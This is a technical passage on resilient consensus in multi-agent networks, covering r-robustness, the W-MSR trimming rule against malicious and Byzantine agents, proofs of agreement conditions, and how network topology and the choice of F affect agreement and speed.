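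Edge expansion is another common measure of how well a network holds together. It is the smallest ratio of links leaving a group to agents in the group, among all groups containing at most half the agents. Shahrivar, Pirani and Sundaram (2015), in *Robustness and Algebraic Connectivity of Random Interdependent Networks*, compare what connectivity, edge expansion and r-robustness guarantee when you divide a network into two groups. A connectivity of r guarantees that the agents in one group have r outside neighbours in total. An edge expansion of r guarantees r outside neighbours per agent on average, while r-robustness guarantees that one agent has r on its own. In the hundred-agent network with one cross-link per agent, each half has fifty outside neighbours in total but only one per agent.

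If the agents in a group average more than r − 1 outside neighbours, at least one of them must have r or more. An edge expansion above r − 1 therefore guarantees r-robustness, because in any pair of disjoint groups, at least one contains no more than half the agents. The converse is false, since Shahrivar and colleagues describe t-robust networks whose edge expansion is at most t/2. Vertex expansion, which counts a group's distinct outside neighbours instead of its links, gives no such guarantee, because a group can have many outside neighbours even if each of its agents has only a few.

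On many random networks, however, connectivity and robustness nearly coincide. Zhang and colleagues studied networks in which each possible link exists independently with probability p. They found that r-robustness has the same threshold as a connectivity of r:

p = (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n) / n

As n grows, almost all networks with p sufficiently above this threshold have both properties, and almost none with p sufficiently below it have either. For a thousand agents and r = 3, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.1%, or roughly eleven neighbours per agent, although the theorem concerns the limit of large n. Connectivity is therefore most misleading when a network has a regular structure or tight clusters with few links per agent between them.

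### The maximum, and the effect of losing links

No network of n agents can be more than ⌈n/2⌉-robust. If you divide the agents into two groups as evenly as possible, no agent can have more than ⌈n/2⌉ neighbours outside its own group, because there are no more than ⌈n/2⌉ agents there. The complete network reaches this maximum, because at least one of any two disjoint groups contains no more than half the agents, and each of its members is linked to every agent outside the group. The complete network is also (⌈n/2⌉, n)-robust.

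Other networks can also reach the maximum r. The square with a diagonal is 2-robust, the most that four agents can achieve, although it lacks one link. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) works out how few links are enough.

Adding links never reduces robustness, and removing them reduces it by a limited amount. If each agent in an (r,s)-robust network loses at most k incoming links, with k < r, the network remains at least (r − k, s)-robust, because an agent with r neighbours outside its group keeps at least r − k of them. The network can therefore lose many links in total and keep some robustness, provided that no single agent loses too many.

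Robustness also gives a stronger guarantee than connectivity when a network loses agents. A network with connectivity r is guaranteed to stay connected only if it loses at most r − 1 agents in total, whereas an r-robust network stays connected even if every remaining agent loses up to r − 1 neighbours. Similarly, if a network is (2F + 1)-robust and each normal agent has at most F misbehaving neighbours, the normal agents alone form an (F + 1)-robust network.

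## How robust must the network be against each kind of attacker?

The robustness a network needs depends on how many agents may misbehave, where they may be and whether they can send different values to different neighbours. The safety lemma guarantees that every normal agent stays in range on any network, so robustness affects only whether the agents agree. The table gives the conditions that LeBlanc and colleagues state for fixed networks in which every normal agent uses W-MSR.

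| Attackers | Sufficient for agreement | Necessary for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| F-total, malicious | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | the same |
| F-local, malicious | (2F + 1)-robust | (F + 1)-robust |
| F-total or F-local, Byzantine | normal agents alone form an (F + 1)-robust network, whichever agents are Byzantine | the same |
| f-fraction-local, malicious | p-fraction robust for some p > 2f | p-fraction robust for some p > f |
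| f-fraction-local, Byzantine | normal agents alone form a p-fraction robust network for some p > f | the same, but with p ≥ f |

The last two rows use fractions of neighbours instead of counts. A network is p-fraction robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least a fraction p of its neighbours outside that group.

A sufficient condition guarantees agreement for all initial values and all permitted attackers. If a network does not meet a necessary condition, the agents may still agree in many cases, but at least one combination of initial values and attackers will prevent agreement.

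### How malicious agents block agreement

The first row has an exact condition, which takes two proofs. To show that the condition is necessary, suppose a network is not (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. Then it has two disjoint groups, S₁ and S₂, with two properties. Each group has a member with at most F neighbours outside the group, and no more than F agents in the two groups together have more outside neighbours than that. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

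1. It takes over every agent in S₁ or S₂ that has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group. There are at most F of these, so the F-total model allows it.
2. The agents in S₁ start at 0, those in S₂ start at 1, and any others start at 1/2. The malicious agents keep their starting values forever.
3. A normal agent in S₁ receives 0 from everyone in its group and at most F values from outside. It discards any that are larger than 0 and stays at 0.
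4. By the same reasoning, a normal agent in S₂ stays at 1.

Each group still contains a normal agent, so the normal agents never agree. The malicious agents break the rule by holding their values constant, because each receives at least F + 1 different values from outside its group, and an agent following W-MSR would keep one of them and change its own value.

This is a worst case. The same number of malicious agents elsewhere in the network might do no harm.

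### Why enough robustness forces agreement

To prove that (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness is sufficient, LeBlanc and colleagues assume that the normal agents do not agree and derive a contradiction. The highest normal value, M(t), never rises, and the lowest, m(t), never falls. Since M(t) cannot drop below m(0) and m(t) cannot rise above M(0), they approach limits, M∞ and m∞. Every normal value lies between m(t) and M(t), so the agents would agree if the two limits were equal. The assumption that they do not agree therefore means that M∞ is larger than m∞.

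As a numerical example, take the square with a diagonal, which is (2,2)-robust, with three normal agents, one malicious agent and F = 1. No agent has more than three neighbours, so with equal weights every weight is at least α = 1/4. Suppose the limits are 10 and 0.

1. Choose a distance ε₀ small enough that M∞ − ε₀ is still above m∞ + ε₀. The high group contains every agent above M∞ − ε₀, malicious agents included, and the low group contains every agent below m∞ + ε₀. With ε₀ = 1, these are the agents above 9 and the agents below 1.
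2. Choose a much smaller distance δ, and wait until M(t) is below M∞ + δ and m(t) is above m∞ − δ. With δ = 0.01, all normal values now lie between −0.01 and 10.01. Both groups contain a normal agent, because M(t) can never be below its limit and m(t) can never be above its own.
3. Use robustness to find a normal agent, in one of the groups, with at least F + 1 neighbours outside its group. If every member of a group has that many, then so does the normal agent in it. Otherwise at least F + 1 agents in the two groups have that many, and at most F of them are malicious.
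4. Suppose this agent is in the high group. Its outside neighbours all hold M∞ − ε₀ or less, which is lower than its own value. It discards at most F of them, so it keeps at least one and gives it a weight of at least α. None of the other values it keeps is above M∞ + δ. Its next value is therefore at most

 α(M∞ − ε₀) + (1 − α)(M∞ + δ) = M∞ − ε₁, where ε₁ = αε₀ − (1 − α)δ.

In the example, this is 9/4 + (3/4) × 10.01, or about 9.76.
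5. Redraw the groups with ε₁ in place of ε₀. The high group now covers values above 9.76, and the low group covers values below 0.24. The agent from step 4 has left the high group. No normal agent has joined it, because an agent that was at 9 or below gives its own value a weight of at least 1/4 and so ends up at 9.76 or below. The same holds for the low group.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the new groups. Every round removes at least one normal agent from one of the groups, so after at most N rounds, where N is the number of normal agents, one group has no normal agents left.

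In the example, this takes at most three rounds, and the distances shrink from 1 to 0.2425, 0.0531 and 0.0058. If the high group becomes empty, all three normal agents are at 9.994 or below, which is impossible because the highest normal value can never fall below its limit of 10. If the low group becomes empty, the lowest normal value is above its limit of 0, which is also impossible. The two limits must therefore be equal.

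The contradiction requires the last distance to be greater than zero, so δ must be small. Any δ below ε₀ · αᴺ/(1 − αᴺ) works. Here that bound is 1/63, or about 0.016.

### Checking the proof by machine

Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, rewrote this proof for Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit definitions and axioms. The theorem held up, but they found several gaps in the published argument:

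- LeBlanc and colleagues had called the proof of the safety lemma straightforward and only outlined it. Tekriwal and colleagues wrote out the cases.
- In step 3, the published proof considered only the case where at least F + 1 agents have enough outside neighbours. It did not cover pairs of groups that count as robust because every member of one group has enough. To cover these, one has to show that both groups still contain a normal agent in every round until one of them runs out.
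- In step 4, the published proof took it for granted that the agent uses no value above M(t). A malicious neighbour may well send a higher value, so this also needs an argument.
- The published proof of necessity described the attack without giving a full example, including weights that satisfy the rules. The starting values of 0, 1/2 and 1 above are the ones Tekriwal and colleagues chose.
- The original paper defined weights only for normal agents. Yet a malicious agent is one that departs from the weighted update at some point, and this means nothing if the agent has no weights. Tekriwal and colleagues gave weights to every agent, which does not restrict attackers because they are free to ignore them.

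They also found the theorem ambiguous. The true version is that the network is robust enough if and only if the agents agree for every choice of attackers and initial values. The theorem could also mean that, for each particular choice, the agents agree if and only if the network is robust enough, which is false. The square without its diagonal is not (2,2)-robust, but if all its normal agents start at 5, they stay at 5 and agree. The proof of necessity needs the true version because it has to be free to pick the attackers and the initial values.

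The formal proof, checked in Coq, took six person-months and about 11,000 lines of code. It covers only the first row of the table, on fixed networks, and assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round. The article's prose, which Coq did not check, has at least one error. It describes both M(t) and m(t) as decreasing, but m(t) never decreases.

### When the number of malicious agents has no limit

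Under the F-local model, the network may contain far more than F malicious agents in total. Having F + 1 agents with enough outside neighbours is therefore not enough for the proof, because all of them could be malicious. The proof instead needs a normal agent with more outside neighbours.

The proof uses the same high and low groups as before, but without the malicious agents. If the network is (2F + 1)-robust, some agent in one of these groups has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. At most F of those are malicious, so at least F + 1 are normal agents with less extreme values. The agent discards at most F of them and keeps at least one, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

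The necessary condition, (F + 1)-robustness, applies even when there are no attackers. A network that lacks it has two groups in which no agent has more than F neighbours outside its own group. These groups can stay stuck at the lowest and highest values, as happened in the eight-agent network with F = 2. Zhang and Sundaram had already proved both conditions in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011).

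That leaves a gap between F + 1 and 2F + 1. LeBlanc and colleagues show that the sufficient condition cannot simply be lowered, by constructing a 2F-robust network that fails for every F ≥ 1. With F = 1, it has ten agents:

- c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ are all linked to one another.
- a₁ and a₂ are linked to each other and to c₁ and c₂.
- b₁ and b₂ are linked to each other and to c₃ and c₄.
- x receives values only from a₁ and a₂, and y only from b₁ and b₂. Nobody receives anything from x or y.

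Let a₁ and b₁ be malicious, with a₁ always sending 0 and b₁ always sending 10. No normal agent has more than one malicious neighbour, so the F-local model allows this. Suppose x starts at 0, y starts at 10 and the other normal agents start at 5. In each round, x receives 0 from a₁ and 5 from a₂. Only the 5 is larger than x's own value, so x discards it and stays at 0. Similarly, y discards the 5 from b₂ and stays at 10. The agents in the middle discard whatever the malicious agents send and stay at 5.

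Some other 2F-robust networks do tolerate F malicious neighbours per agent. A complete network of four agents is also only 2-robust, but it withstands one malicious agent. Every normal agent in a complete network has all the attackers as neighbours, so the F-local model permits at most F attackers in total. The exact condition in the first row therefore applies, and the four-agent network meets it. In the gap, r-robustness alone does not determine whether W-MSR will work.

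### What changes when attackers can send different values

The square with a diagonal can withstand any one malicious agent, but a single Byzantine agent can prevent the others from agreeing. Agent 1 is linked to all the others, and the remaining links are 2–3 and 3–4. Suppose agent 1 is Byzantine, agent 2 starts at 0, and agents 3 and 4 start at 10. Agent 1 sends 0 to agent 2 and 10 to agents 3 and 4. Agent 2 receives a single 10, from agent 3, and discards it. Agent 3 receives a single 0, from agent 2, and discards it. Agent 4 receives only 10s, so all three agents keep their starting values.

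This would not work if agent 1 had to send everyone the same value. If it had sent 0 to all three, agent 3 would have received two 0s, kept one and moved down to 6.7.

A Byzantine agent can send each group the value that group already holds, so only normal neighbours can be relied on to pull the groups together. The condition therefore concerns only the network of normal agents. If that network is not (F + 1)-robust, it has two groups in which no agent has more than F normal neighbours outside its own group, and the Byzantine agents can keep both groups at their current values. If it is (F + 1)-robust, the earlier proof applies to groups of normal agents, because some agent in one of the groups always has F + 1 normal neighbours with less extreme values.

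The condition must hold for every set of agents that might be Byzantine. It is worded the same way for the F-total and F-local models, but fewer networks satisfy it under the F-local model because that model allows more such sets.

If the whole network is (2F + 1)-robust, the normal agents always form an (F + 1)-robust network, so there is no need to check every possible set of Byzantine agents. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives this simpler condition for F-total Byzantine agents, and *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives it for F-local ones. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a complete network of four agents is not 3-robust, but it withstands one Byzantine agent because any three of its agents form a 2-robust network.

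### The partition condition

Vaidya and colleagues independently found the condition for F-total Byzantine agents and expressed it differently. For two disjoint groups P and Q, they write P ⇒ Q if some agent in Q has at least F + 1 neighbours in P. Now divide all the agents into four sets, A, L, C and R. There may be at most F agents in A, and L and R must not be empty. The partition condition says that, for every such division, at least one of these holds:

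- C ∪ R ⇒ L
- L ∪ C ⇒ R

(The symbol ∪ joins two sets into one.) This condition matches the third row of the table. A represents the Byzantine agents, L and R are disjoint groups of normal agents, and C holds the remaining normal agents. C ∪ R contains every normal agent outside L, so C ∪ R ⇒ L means that some agent in L has at least F + 1 normal neighbours outside L, which makes L (F + 1)-reachable within the normal network. The second line is the same condition for R. The normal network is (F + 1)-robust exactly when every choice of L, C and R satisfies at least one of these two conditions. Letting A vary covers every possible set of attackers.

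Vaidya and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary for any safe rule in which an agent uses only its own current value and the values it has just received. W-MSR works on every network that meets the condition. So against F-total Byzantine agents, no other rule of this kind can succeed on a network where W-MSR fails. The result for malicious agents in the first row of the table doesn't imply this, because its proof of necessity covers only W-MSR.

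Defeating every rule of this kind takes a slightly stronger attack than the one on the square. Suppose every agent in L holds 0 and every agent in R holds 10. The Byzantine agents send a value below 0 to agents in L and a value above 10 to agents in R. An agent in L then has at most F neighbours reporting values lower than its own and at most F reporting higher ones, so it cannot safely move, just like an agent with only 2F neighbours.

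In a second report, Vaidya and colleagues restate the partition condition in terms of what is left after trimming. A reduced graph is formed by removing any set of up to F agents, with all their links, and then deleting any set of up to F more incoming links at each remaining agent. The partition condition holds if and only if every reduced graph has exactly one source component. A source component is a set of agents that can all reach one another along directed paths and that no outside agent can reach. When there is only one, its members have paths to every other agent, which is exactly what plain averaging needs to reach agreement without faults.

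For the complete network of four with F = 1, removing one agent leaves three agents with two incoming links each. If you then delete one incoming link at each agent, every agent still hears from one of the other two. Two or three of the agents always form a loop that reaches everyone, so there is one source component. In the square with a diagonal, removing agent 1 leaves agents 2, 3 and 4 in a line. Deleting the link into 2 from 3 and the link into 3 from 2 cuts agent 2 off from the other two. This creates two source components, so the condition fails.

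Vaidya and colleagues also show that when the condition holds, the source component has at least F + 1 members, so the agents whose values spread to everyone else outnumber the possible faults.

### The smallest complete networks

For complete networks, these conditions reduce to a minimum number of agents. A complete network of n agents is ⌈n/2⌉-robust.

If attackers can send different values to different neighbours, remove F of them. The n − F normal agents form a complete network, which is ⌈(n − F)/2⌉-robust. This has to be at least F + 1, so n − F must be at least 2F + 1, giving

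n ≥ 3F + 1.

This is the limit that Pease and colleagues found for exact agreement.

If attackers must broadcast one value to everyone, the network has to be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. A complete network is (⌈n/2⌉, n)-robust, so ⌈n/2⌉ has to be at least F + 1, giving

n ≥ 2F + 1.

The difference appears with only three agents. Suppose F = 1 and the two normal agents hold the values 0 and 10. The third agent is Byzantine and sends 0 to the agent at 0 and 10 to the agent at 10. Each normal agent discards the other's value, so neither moves.

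A malicious agent has to send the same value to both normal agents. If it sends 10 or more, the agent at 0 sees two higher values, keeps the lower one, 10, and moves to 5. If it sends 0 or less, the agent at 10 moves to 5 in the same way. If it sends a value in between, such as 4, each normal agent discards the other's value but keeps the 4, so they move to 2 and 7. With equal weights, the gap between the normal agents halves in every round, whatever the malicious agent broadcasts.

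The network needs more agents when messages can be delayed, because an agent may miss F of its neighbours' values and discard F more. In the asynchronous version of the partition condition, P ⇒ Q therefore requires some agent in Q to have 2F + 1 neighbours in P. If n is at most 5F, you can put up to F agents in A and divide the rest into L and R with at most 2F in each. Neither group can then supply 2F + 1 neighbours, so n must be at least 5F + 1.

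| F | Malicious (2F + 1) | Byzantine (3F + 1) | (2F + 1)-robust (4F + 1) | Byzantine, asynchronous (5F + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The fourth column gives the number of agents at which a complete network becomes (2F + 1)-robust. If the network is synchronous, this is F more agents than it needs against Byzantine attackers and 2F more than it needs against malicious ones.

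### Limits on the share of bad neighbours

Under the f-fraction-local model, an agent with d neighbours has at most fd attackers among them and discards at most fd values from each end. If it has more than 2fd neighbours outside its group, more than fd of them are normal, so it keeps at least one of their values. With f = 1/4, an agent with 20 neighbours needs 11 outside its group, and an agent with 4 needs 3.

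LeBlanc and colleagues state the condition in the Byzantine row for the network of normal agents alone, where Byzantine neighbours no longer count towards an agent's total. Read literally, the condition is not sufficient. In one counterexample, there are two complete groups of five normal agents, each agent has two links to the other group, and two Byzantine agents are linked to everyone. Each normal agent then has eight neighbours, two of them Byzantine, so with f = 1/4 it discards up to two values from each end.

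Two of each agent's six normal neighbours, or a third, are in the other group. The normal network is also 1/3-fraction robust. A pair of groups could violate this only if every agent in both had at least five of its six normal neighbours inside its own group. Each group would then have at least six members, but there are only ten normal agents. The agents can still fail to agree, even though the condition seems to hold because 1/3 is more than 1/4. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, and the Byzantine agents send each group its own value, every agent discards the two values from the other group and stays where it is.

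The problem disappears if you measure the share against all of an agent's neighbours, including Byzantine ones. Two out of eight is exactly 1/4, which is not more than f. At exactly f, the outcome depends on rounding. An agent with nine neighbours would also discard only two values from each end, so three outside neighbours would be enough to change its value.

*Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (2013) studies the same model for agents that change their values continuously instead of in rounds. It also gives separate necessary and sufficient conditions.

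### Networks that change over time

Links may come and go, for instance when the agents are moving robots, but LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the network need not be robust in every round. Against F-total malicious agents, it is enough for the network to be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust at least once every c rounds, for some fixed c. For F-local malicious agents and for both Byzantine models, the same holds with (2F + 1)-robustness. Under the F-local model, the limit of F attackers per neighbourhood must hold in every round, even when the network is not robust.

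The proof barely changes. In a robust round, at least one normal agent still leaves the high or the low group. In the rounds between, it may be that no agent leaves, but none rejoins, because every normal agent gives its own value a weight of at least α. An agent pulled away from the top can drift back towards it but cannot reach it in a limited number of rounds. The groups now take up to Nc rounds to empty instead of N, so δ has to be even smaller.

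LeBlanc and colleagues tested this in a simulation with fourteen agents and F = 1, in which the agent with the most neighbours was malicious. The full network was (2,2)-robust, but in nine rounds out of ten they removed each directed link with probability one half. The normal agents still reached agreement, but more slowly.

Plain averaging without attackers works on much sparser networks. It works if the links from several rounds, taken together, give one agent a path to all the others, even if no single round does. W-MSR needs more than this because an agent keeps no record of earlier rounds, so it must have enough neighbours at the same time. Suppose that F = 1 and each agent hears from a different neighbour in each round, until it has heard from everyone. Taken together, the links form a complete network. But in any one round an agent receives only one value, which it discards if it differs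 from its own, so no agent ever changes its value.

Vaidya and colleagues consider delays in which agents may skip some updates or use values that are a few rounds old, within known limits. They expect the synchronous partition condition to remain necessary and sufficient, but do not prove it.

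## On which networks does trimming help, and on which does it do harm?

Trimming protects agents from an attacker's values, but it can also stop honest agents from learning each other's values. Plain averaging spreads every value, including the attacker's. Which problem is worse depends on the network, even when there are only four agents.

### Four agents on two networks

Trimming can prevent agreement even when every agent follows the rule. Suppose agents 1 to 4 form a ring and hold 0, 0, 1 and 1 in that order. Each has one neighbour with the same value and one with the other value. Under plain averaging with equal weights, agents 1 and 2 move to (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3, and agents 3 and 4 move to 2/3. The gap shrinks to a third of its size in every round, and all four converge to 1/2. Under W-MSR with F = 1, each agent discards the one value that differs from its own, so no agent's value ever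 changes.

On the complete network, an agent at 0 receives 0, 1 and 1. With F = 1, it discards one of the 1s and moves to (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3, while an agent at 1 moves to 2/3. Plain averaging gave the same values on the ring, and the agents again converge to 1/2. Trimming only slows convergence here, because plain averaging on the complete network would have brought the agents to 1/2 in one round.

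If agent 4 is malicious and sends 10 in every round, the other three end up at 10 on both networks under plain averaging. Under W-MSR, they stay at 0, 0 and 1 on the ring. On the complete network, agents 1 and 2 move to 1/3 and agent 3 moves to 1/2 in the first round. The gap between agent 3 and the other two shrinks to a sixth of its previous size in every round, and all three agree on 0.4, close to their initial average of 1/3.

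| | Plain averaging | W-MSR with F = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, no attacker | all converge to 1/2 | stuck at 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Complete network, no attacker | all reach 1/2 in one round | all converge to 1/2 |
| Ring, agent 4 sends 10 | others converge to 10 | others stuck at 0, 0, 1 |
| Complete network, agent 4 sends 10 | others converge to 10 | others converge to 0.4 |

Both rules fail on the ring when there is an attacker, but one failure is worse. If the agents are sensors, readings of 0, 0 and 1 are much more useful than a unanimous 10.

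Trimming doesn't always fail on the ring either. If the values alternate as 0, 1, 0, 1, both of an agent's neighbours hold the opposite value. The agent discards one, keeps the other and moves to 1/2, so all four agents agree after one round. Trimming fails on the ring only when the values line up with its weakly linked halves.

### A larger network with a well-placed attacker

LeBlanc and colleagues also used their fourteen-agent network to compare the two rules with all the links in place. The malicious agent, again the best-connected one, tried to prevent agreement and pull the others out of their initial range. It did both under plain averaging. Under W-MSR, the other thirteen agents stayed in range and agreed. They had also done so, more slowly, when many links were missing in most rounds. Both runs use a network that meets the theorem's conditions, so they illustrate the guarantee but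 provide little evidence about networks that don't meet those conditions.

### How much robustness does a given F require?

For malicious agents under the F-total model, the theorems give three cases for W-MSR:

| Robustness of the network | With no attacker | With up to F malicious agents |
|---|---|---|
| Not (F + 1)-robust | agreement can fail | agreement can fail |
| (F + 1)-robust but not (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | agreement is certain | depends on which agents are malicious |
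| (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | agreement is certain | agreement is certain |

Without attackers, plain averaging reaches agreement in all three cases, as long as one agent has paths to all the others. Plain averaging offers no protection in any of them against even one stubborn agent. Trimming therefore has a clear advantage in the bottom row if attackers are likely. In the top row, trimming can prevent an agreement that plain averaging would have reached.

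Large sparse networks often fall into the top row. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) considers a network of 100 agents, two of them malicious, in which every agent has three neighbours. Such a network always contains two separate loops of agents. Each agent on a loop has at least two neighbours on it and at most one elsewhere, so if all agents on one loop share one value and all agents on the other share a different value, W-MSR keeps them at those values even with F = 1. The paper instead has each agent keep giving some weight to its starting value. The agents then generally don't reach full agreement, but their error is bounded even when the network is not robust.

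The five-agent network with every link except 4–5 belongs in the middle row for F = 2. As we saw, agent 1 can block agreement there on its own. By symmetry, so can agent 2 or 3, but neither agent 4 nor agent 5 can. Whenever agent 4 has three neighbours outside its group, every normal agent in that group does too, so some normal agent can always move. The same holds for agent 5.

LeBlanc and colleagues give a similar example with two attackers. In one of their 3-robust networks, agents 5 and 6 can prevent agreement if both are malicious. If agents 1 and 4 are malicious instead, no normal agent has more than one of them as a neighbour, and W-MSR with F = 1 succeeds. The attackers' positions also matter for other filters. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out that the same network can meet their condition if the attackers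 are well spread but fail it if an adversary chooses their positions.

### When the outliers are honest

Trimming does harm on a network in the top row only if the agents' values are similar within its weakly linked groups and differ between them. This may be common, because agents that are close together tend to have both more links to each other and more similar data.

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, tested such a case in machine learning. Each agent trained its own copy of a model and repeatedly combined its parameters with its neighbours'. The network had no attackers and was a dumbbell, with two fully connected groups joined by a single link. One group had images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, and the other had 5 to 9. With a trimmed mean, applied to each parameter separately, the first group's average model reached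 only 50% accuracy. The first group's agent on the link received many models from its own group and only one from the other, so it discarded the one trained on the missing digits.

Giving both groups the same kind of data hid the problem without solving it. In an experiment on photographs, averaging the models within each group produced a model that was over 80% accurate, but averaging the models across both groups produced one that was less than 30% accurate, because the two groups had settled on different models.

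He and colleagues then added a second link between the digit groups. This nearly doubled the spectral gap, from 0.0154 to 0.0286. The spectral gap measures how quickly plain averaging evens out differences, so plain averaging became faster, but the trimmed mean stayed at 50%. An extra link helps plain averaging wherever it speeds up mixing, but a filter may still discard the values that arrive over it.

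He and colleagues' own rule, ClippedGossip, moves a neighbour's value closer to the agent's own before averaging if it is too far away, rather than discarding it. In these tests it spread information as well as plain averaging did. But they also prove that no rule can work on every network of this kind once there is an attacker. Suppose group A holds 0 and has one link to group B and one to a Byzantine agent that pretends to speak for another group. A receives 0 over one link and 1 over the other. The correct average is 0 if B holds 0 and 1/2 if B holds 1, but A receives the same information in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

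### The cost of setting F too high

Choosing a large F to be safe slows agreement and can prevent it. Suppose a complete network has n agents and no attackers, with half the agents at 0 and half at 1. An agent at 0 receives n/2 values of 1, discards F of them, and averages the remaining n − F values, including its own. It moves up to (n/2 − F)/(n − F), and an agent at 1 moves down by the same amount. Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the two groups by F/(n − F).

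| F, with 20 agents | Gap after one round | Rounds until the gap is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 23 |
| 10 | 1 | never |

On an incomplete network, trimming does harm at a smaller F than on a complete one. The five-agent network missing one link is (2,2)-robust, so with F = 1 it is guaranteed to tolerate one malicious agent in any position. Raising F to 2 removes that guarantee, even if there is still only one malicious agent.

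Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, ran simulations that vary both F and B, the true number of attackers. In their sparse network, each robot communicates with the robots whose territories border its own. In the dense version, it also communicates with those robots' neighbours. The sparse network is (2,2)-robust and the dense one is (3,3)-robust. In one experiment, the robots had to agree on a meeting point while attackers tried to lead them away:

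| Rule and network | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, either network | agree | follow the attacker | follow the attackers |
| F = 1, either network | agree | agree | led out of range |
| F = 2, sparse | no agreement | no agreement | no agreement |
| F = 2, dense | agree | agree | agree |

On the sparse network, F = 2 fails in every column because some robots have only two neighbours and discard both neighbours' values whenever these differ from their own. F = 1 is the better choice if there is at most one attacker, and no setting is reliable against two.

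Adding links can also do harm if F is set below the true number of attackers. In another experiment, with 100 robots, two attackers and F = 1, the sparse network succeeded, but on the dense network the robots converged to an attacker's value. Saulnier and colleagues suggest that no robot in the sparse network had both attackers as neighbours. The dense network's extra links increased robustness, but they also exposed more robots to both attackers.

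A low F is even riskier if the attack can move from one agent to another. The simulations in *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) fix F at 5 and vary the number of attackers from 0 to 10. The standard filter could sometimes succeed against more than five attackers if they stayed in place. If the attackers move, there is a large chance that some normal agent will eventually receive more than five malicious values, after which resilient consensus is impossible.

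*Parameter-independent Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus* (Tseng and Vaidya, 2012) presents a rule called Middle that does not use F, but the network's designer must still take F into account, as with the median rule.

### How topology affects speed

The network's links and weights determine how fast plain averaging reaches agreement. In a ring of n agents with equal weights, the slowest-fading differences shrink by a factor of (1 + 2 cos(2π/n))/3 per round. They halve in seven or eight rounds with 12 agents but take about 530 rounds with 100. In a complete network with equal weights, all differences disappear in one round.

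Trimming is harder to analyse because the discarded values change from round to round. Vaidya and colleagues nevertheless derive a bound for their rule on any network that meets the partition condition:

1. Split the normal agents into those in the lower half of their current range and those in the upper half.
2. Start with one of these groups and add every other normal agent that has at least F + 1 neighbours in it. Repeat with the enlarged group until it contains all the normal agents. The partition condition guarantees that this works from at least one of the two halves.
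3. Let l be the number of steps this takes. After l rounds, the range is at most 1 − αˡ/2 times its previous size, where α is the smallest weight any agent uses.

Topology affects the bound through l, which is small when groups have many links between them and can be as large as n − F − 1. In a complete network of four agents, one of them Byzantine, l is 1 and α is 1/2, so the bound guarantees that the range shrinks by at least a quarter per round. In fact the range at least halves, because if the normal agents hold 0, c and 1, with c between 0 and 1, their next values all lie between c/2 and (1 + c)/2.

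On larger networks, the bound guarantees very little. If every agent has ten neighbours, F is 2 and l is 5, then α is 1/7 and the bound guarantees only a 0.003% reduction in the range every five rounds. At that rate, halving the range would take more than 100,000 rounds, though the bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict actual speed.

Saulnier and colleagues compared plain averaging with W-MSR on robots that explored a hallway and shared a map, while an attacker claimed that part of the hallway was blocked. One robot they followed completed its map after 13 rounds under plain averaging and 26 under W-MSR with F = 1. All the W-MSR robots agreed after 36 rounds. W-MSR was slower because a robot using it cannot use new information that comes from only one neighbour. But under plain averaging, the map showed the attacker's false walls, and the robots left that part of the hallway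 unexplored.

Gaucher and colleagues obtain sharper convergence rates for filters that limit how much the differences between an agent's value and its neighbours' values can influence its update. After t rounds, the variance of the normal agents' values is at most (1 − γ(1 − δ))ᵗ times its initial size, where γ measures how well connected the normal agents are and δ is the attackers' influence relative to that connectivity. With γ = 0.1, the bound halves in about 7 rounds if there are no attackers and in about 14 if δ = 0.5.

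The attackers can also shift the normal agents' average a little in each round, and these shifts add up. With the same γ and δ, the bound on the total shift is about nine times the initial standard deviation. Gaucher and colleagues warn that one round always reduces the total error under their conditions, but several rounds may increase it. Poor connectivity therefore slows agreement and gives the attackers more time to bias the result.

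## How can a robust network be checked or built, and what can replace extra links?

Checking whether an arbitrary network is robust enough for W-MSR quickly becomes impractical as the network grows, so it is usually easier to build one whose robustness is known in advance. When links are scarce, relayed messages or information about which agents to trust can sometimes make up for the missing links.

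### Why checking is hard

A direct check goes through every pair of disjoint non-empty groups. Each agent can be in one group, in the other or in neither, which gives 3ⁿ arrangements. Leaving out those with an empty group and counting each pair once, the number of pairs is

(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2

This is 25 for four agents, 966 for seven, 3,025 for eight, 7.1 million for 15 and 424 billion for 25.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for any r ≥ 2, deciding whether a network with two-way links is r-robust is coNP-complete. There is therefore probably no fast method that works on every network, because one would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, and decades of attempts have found none. A single pair of groups is enough to prove that a network is not r-robust, and anyone can check that pair quickly. Nobody knows of an equally short proof for every network that is r-robust.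 The case r = 1 is easy, because a network with two-way links is 1-robust exactly when it is connected.

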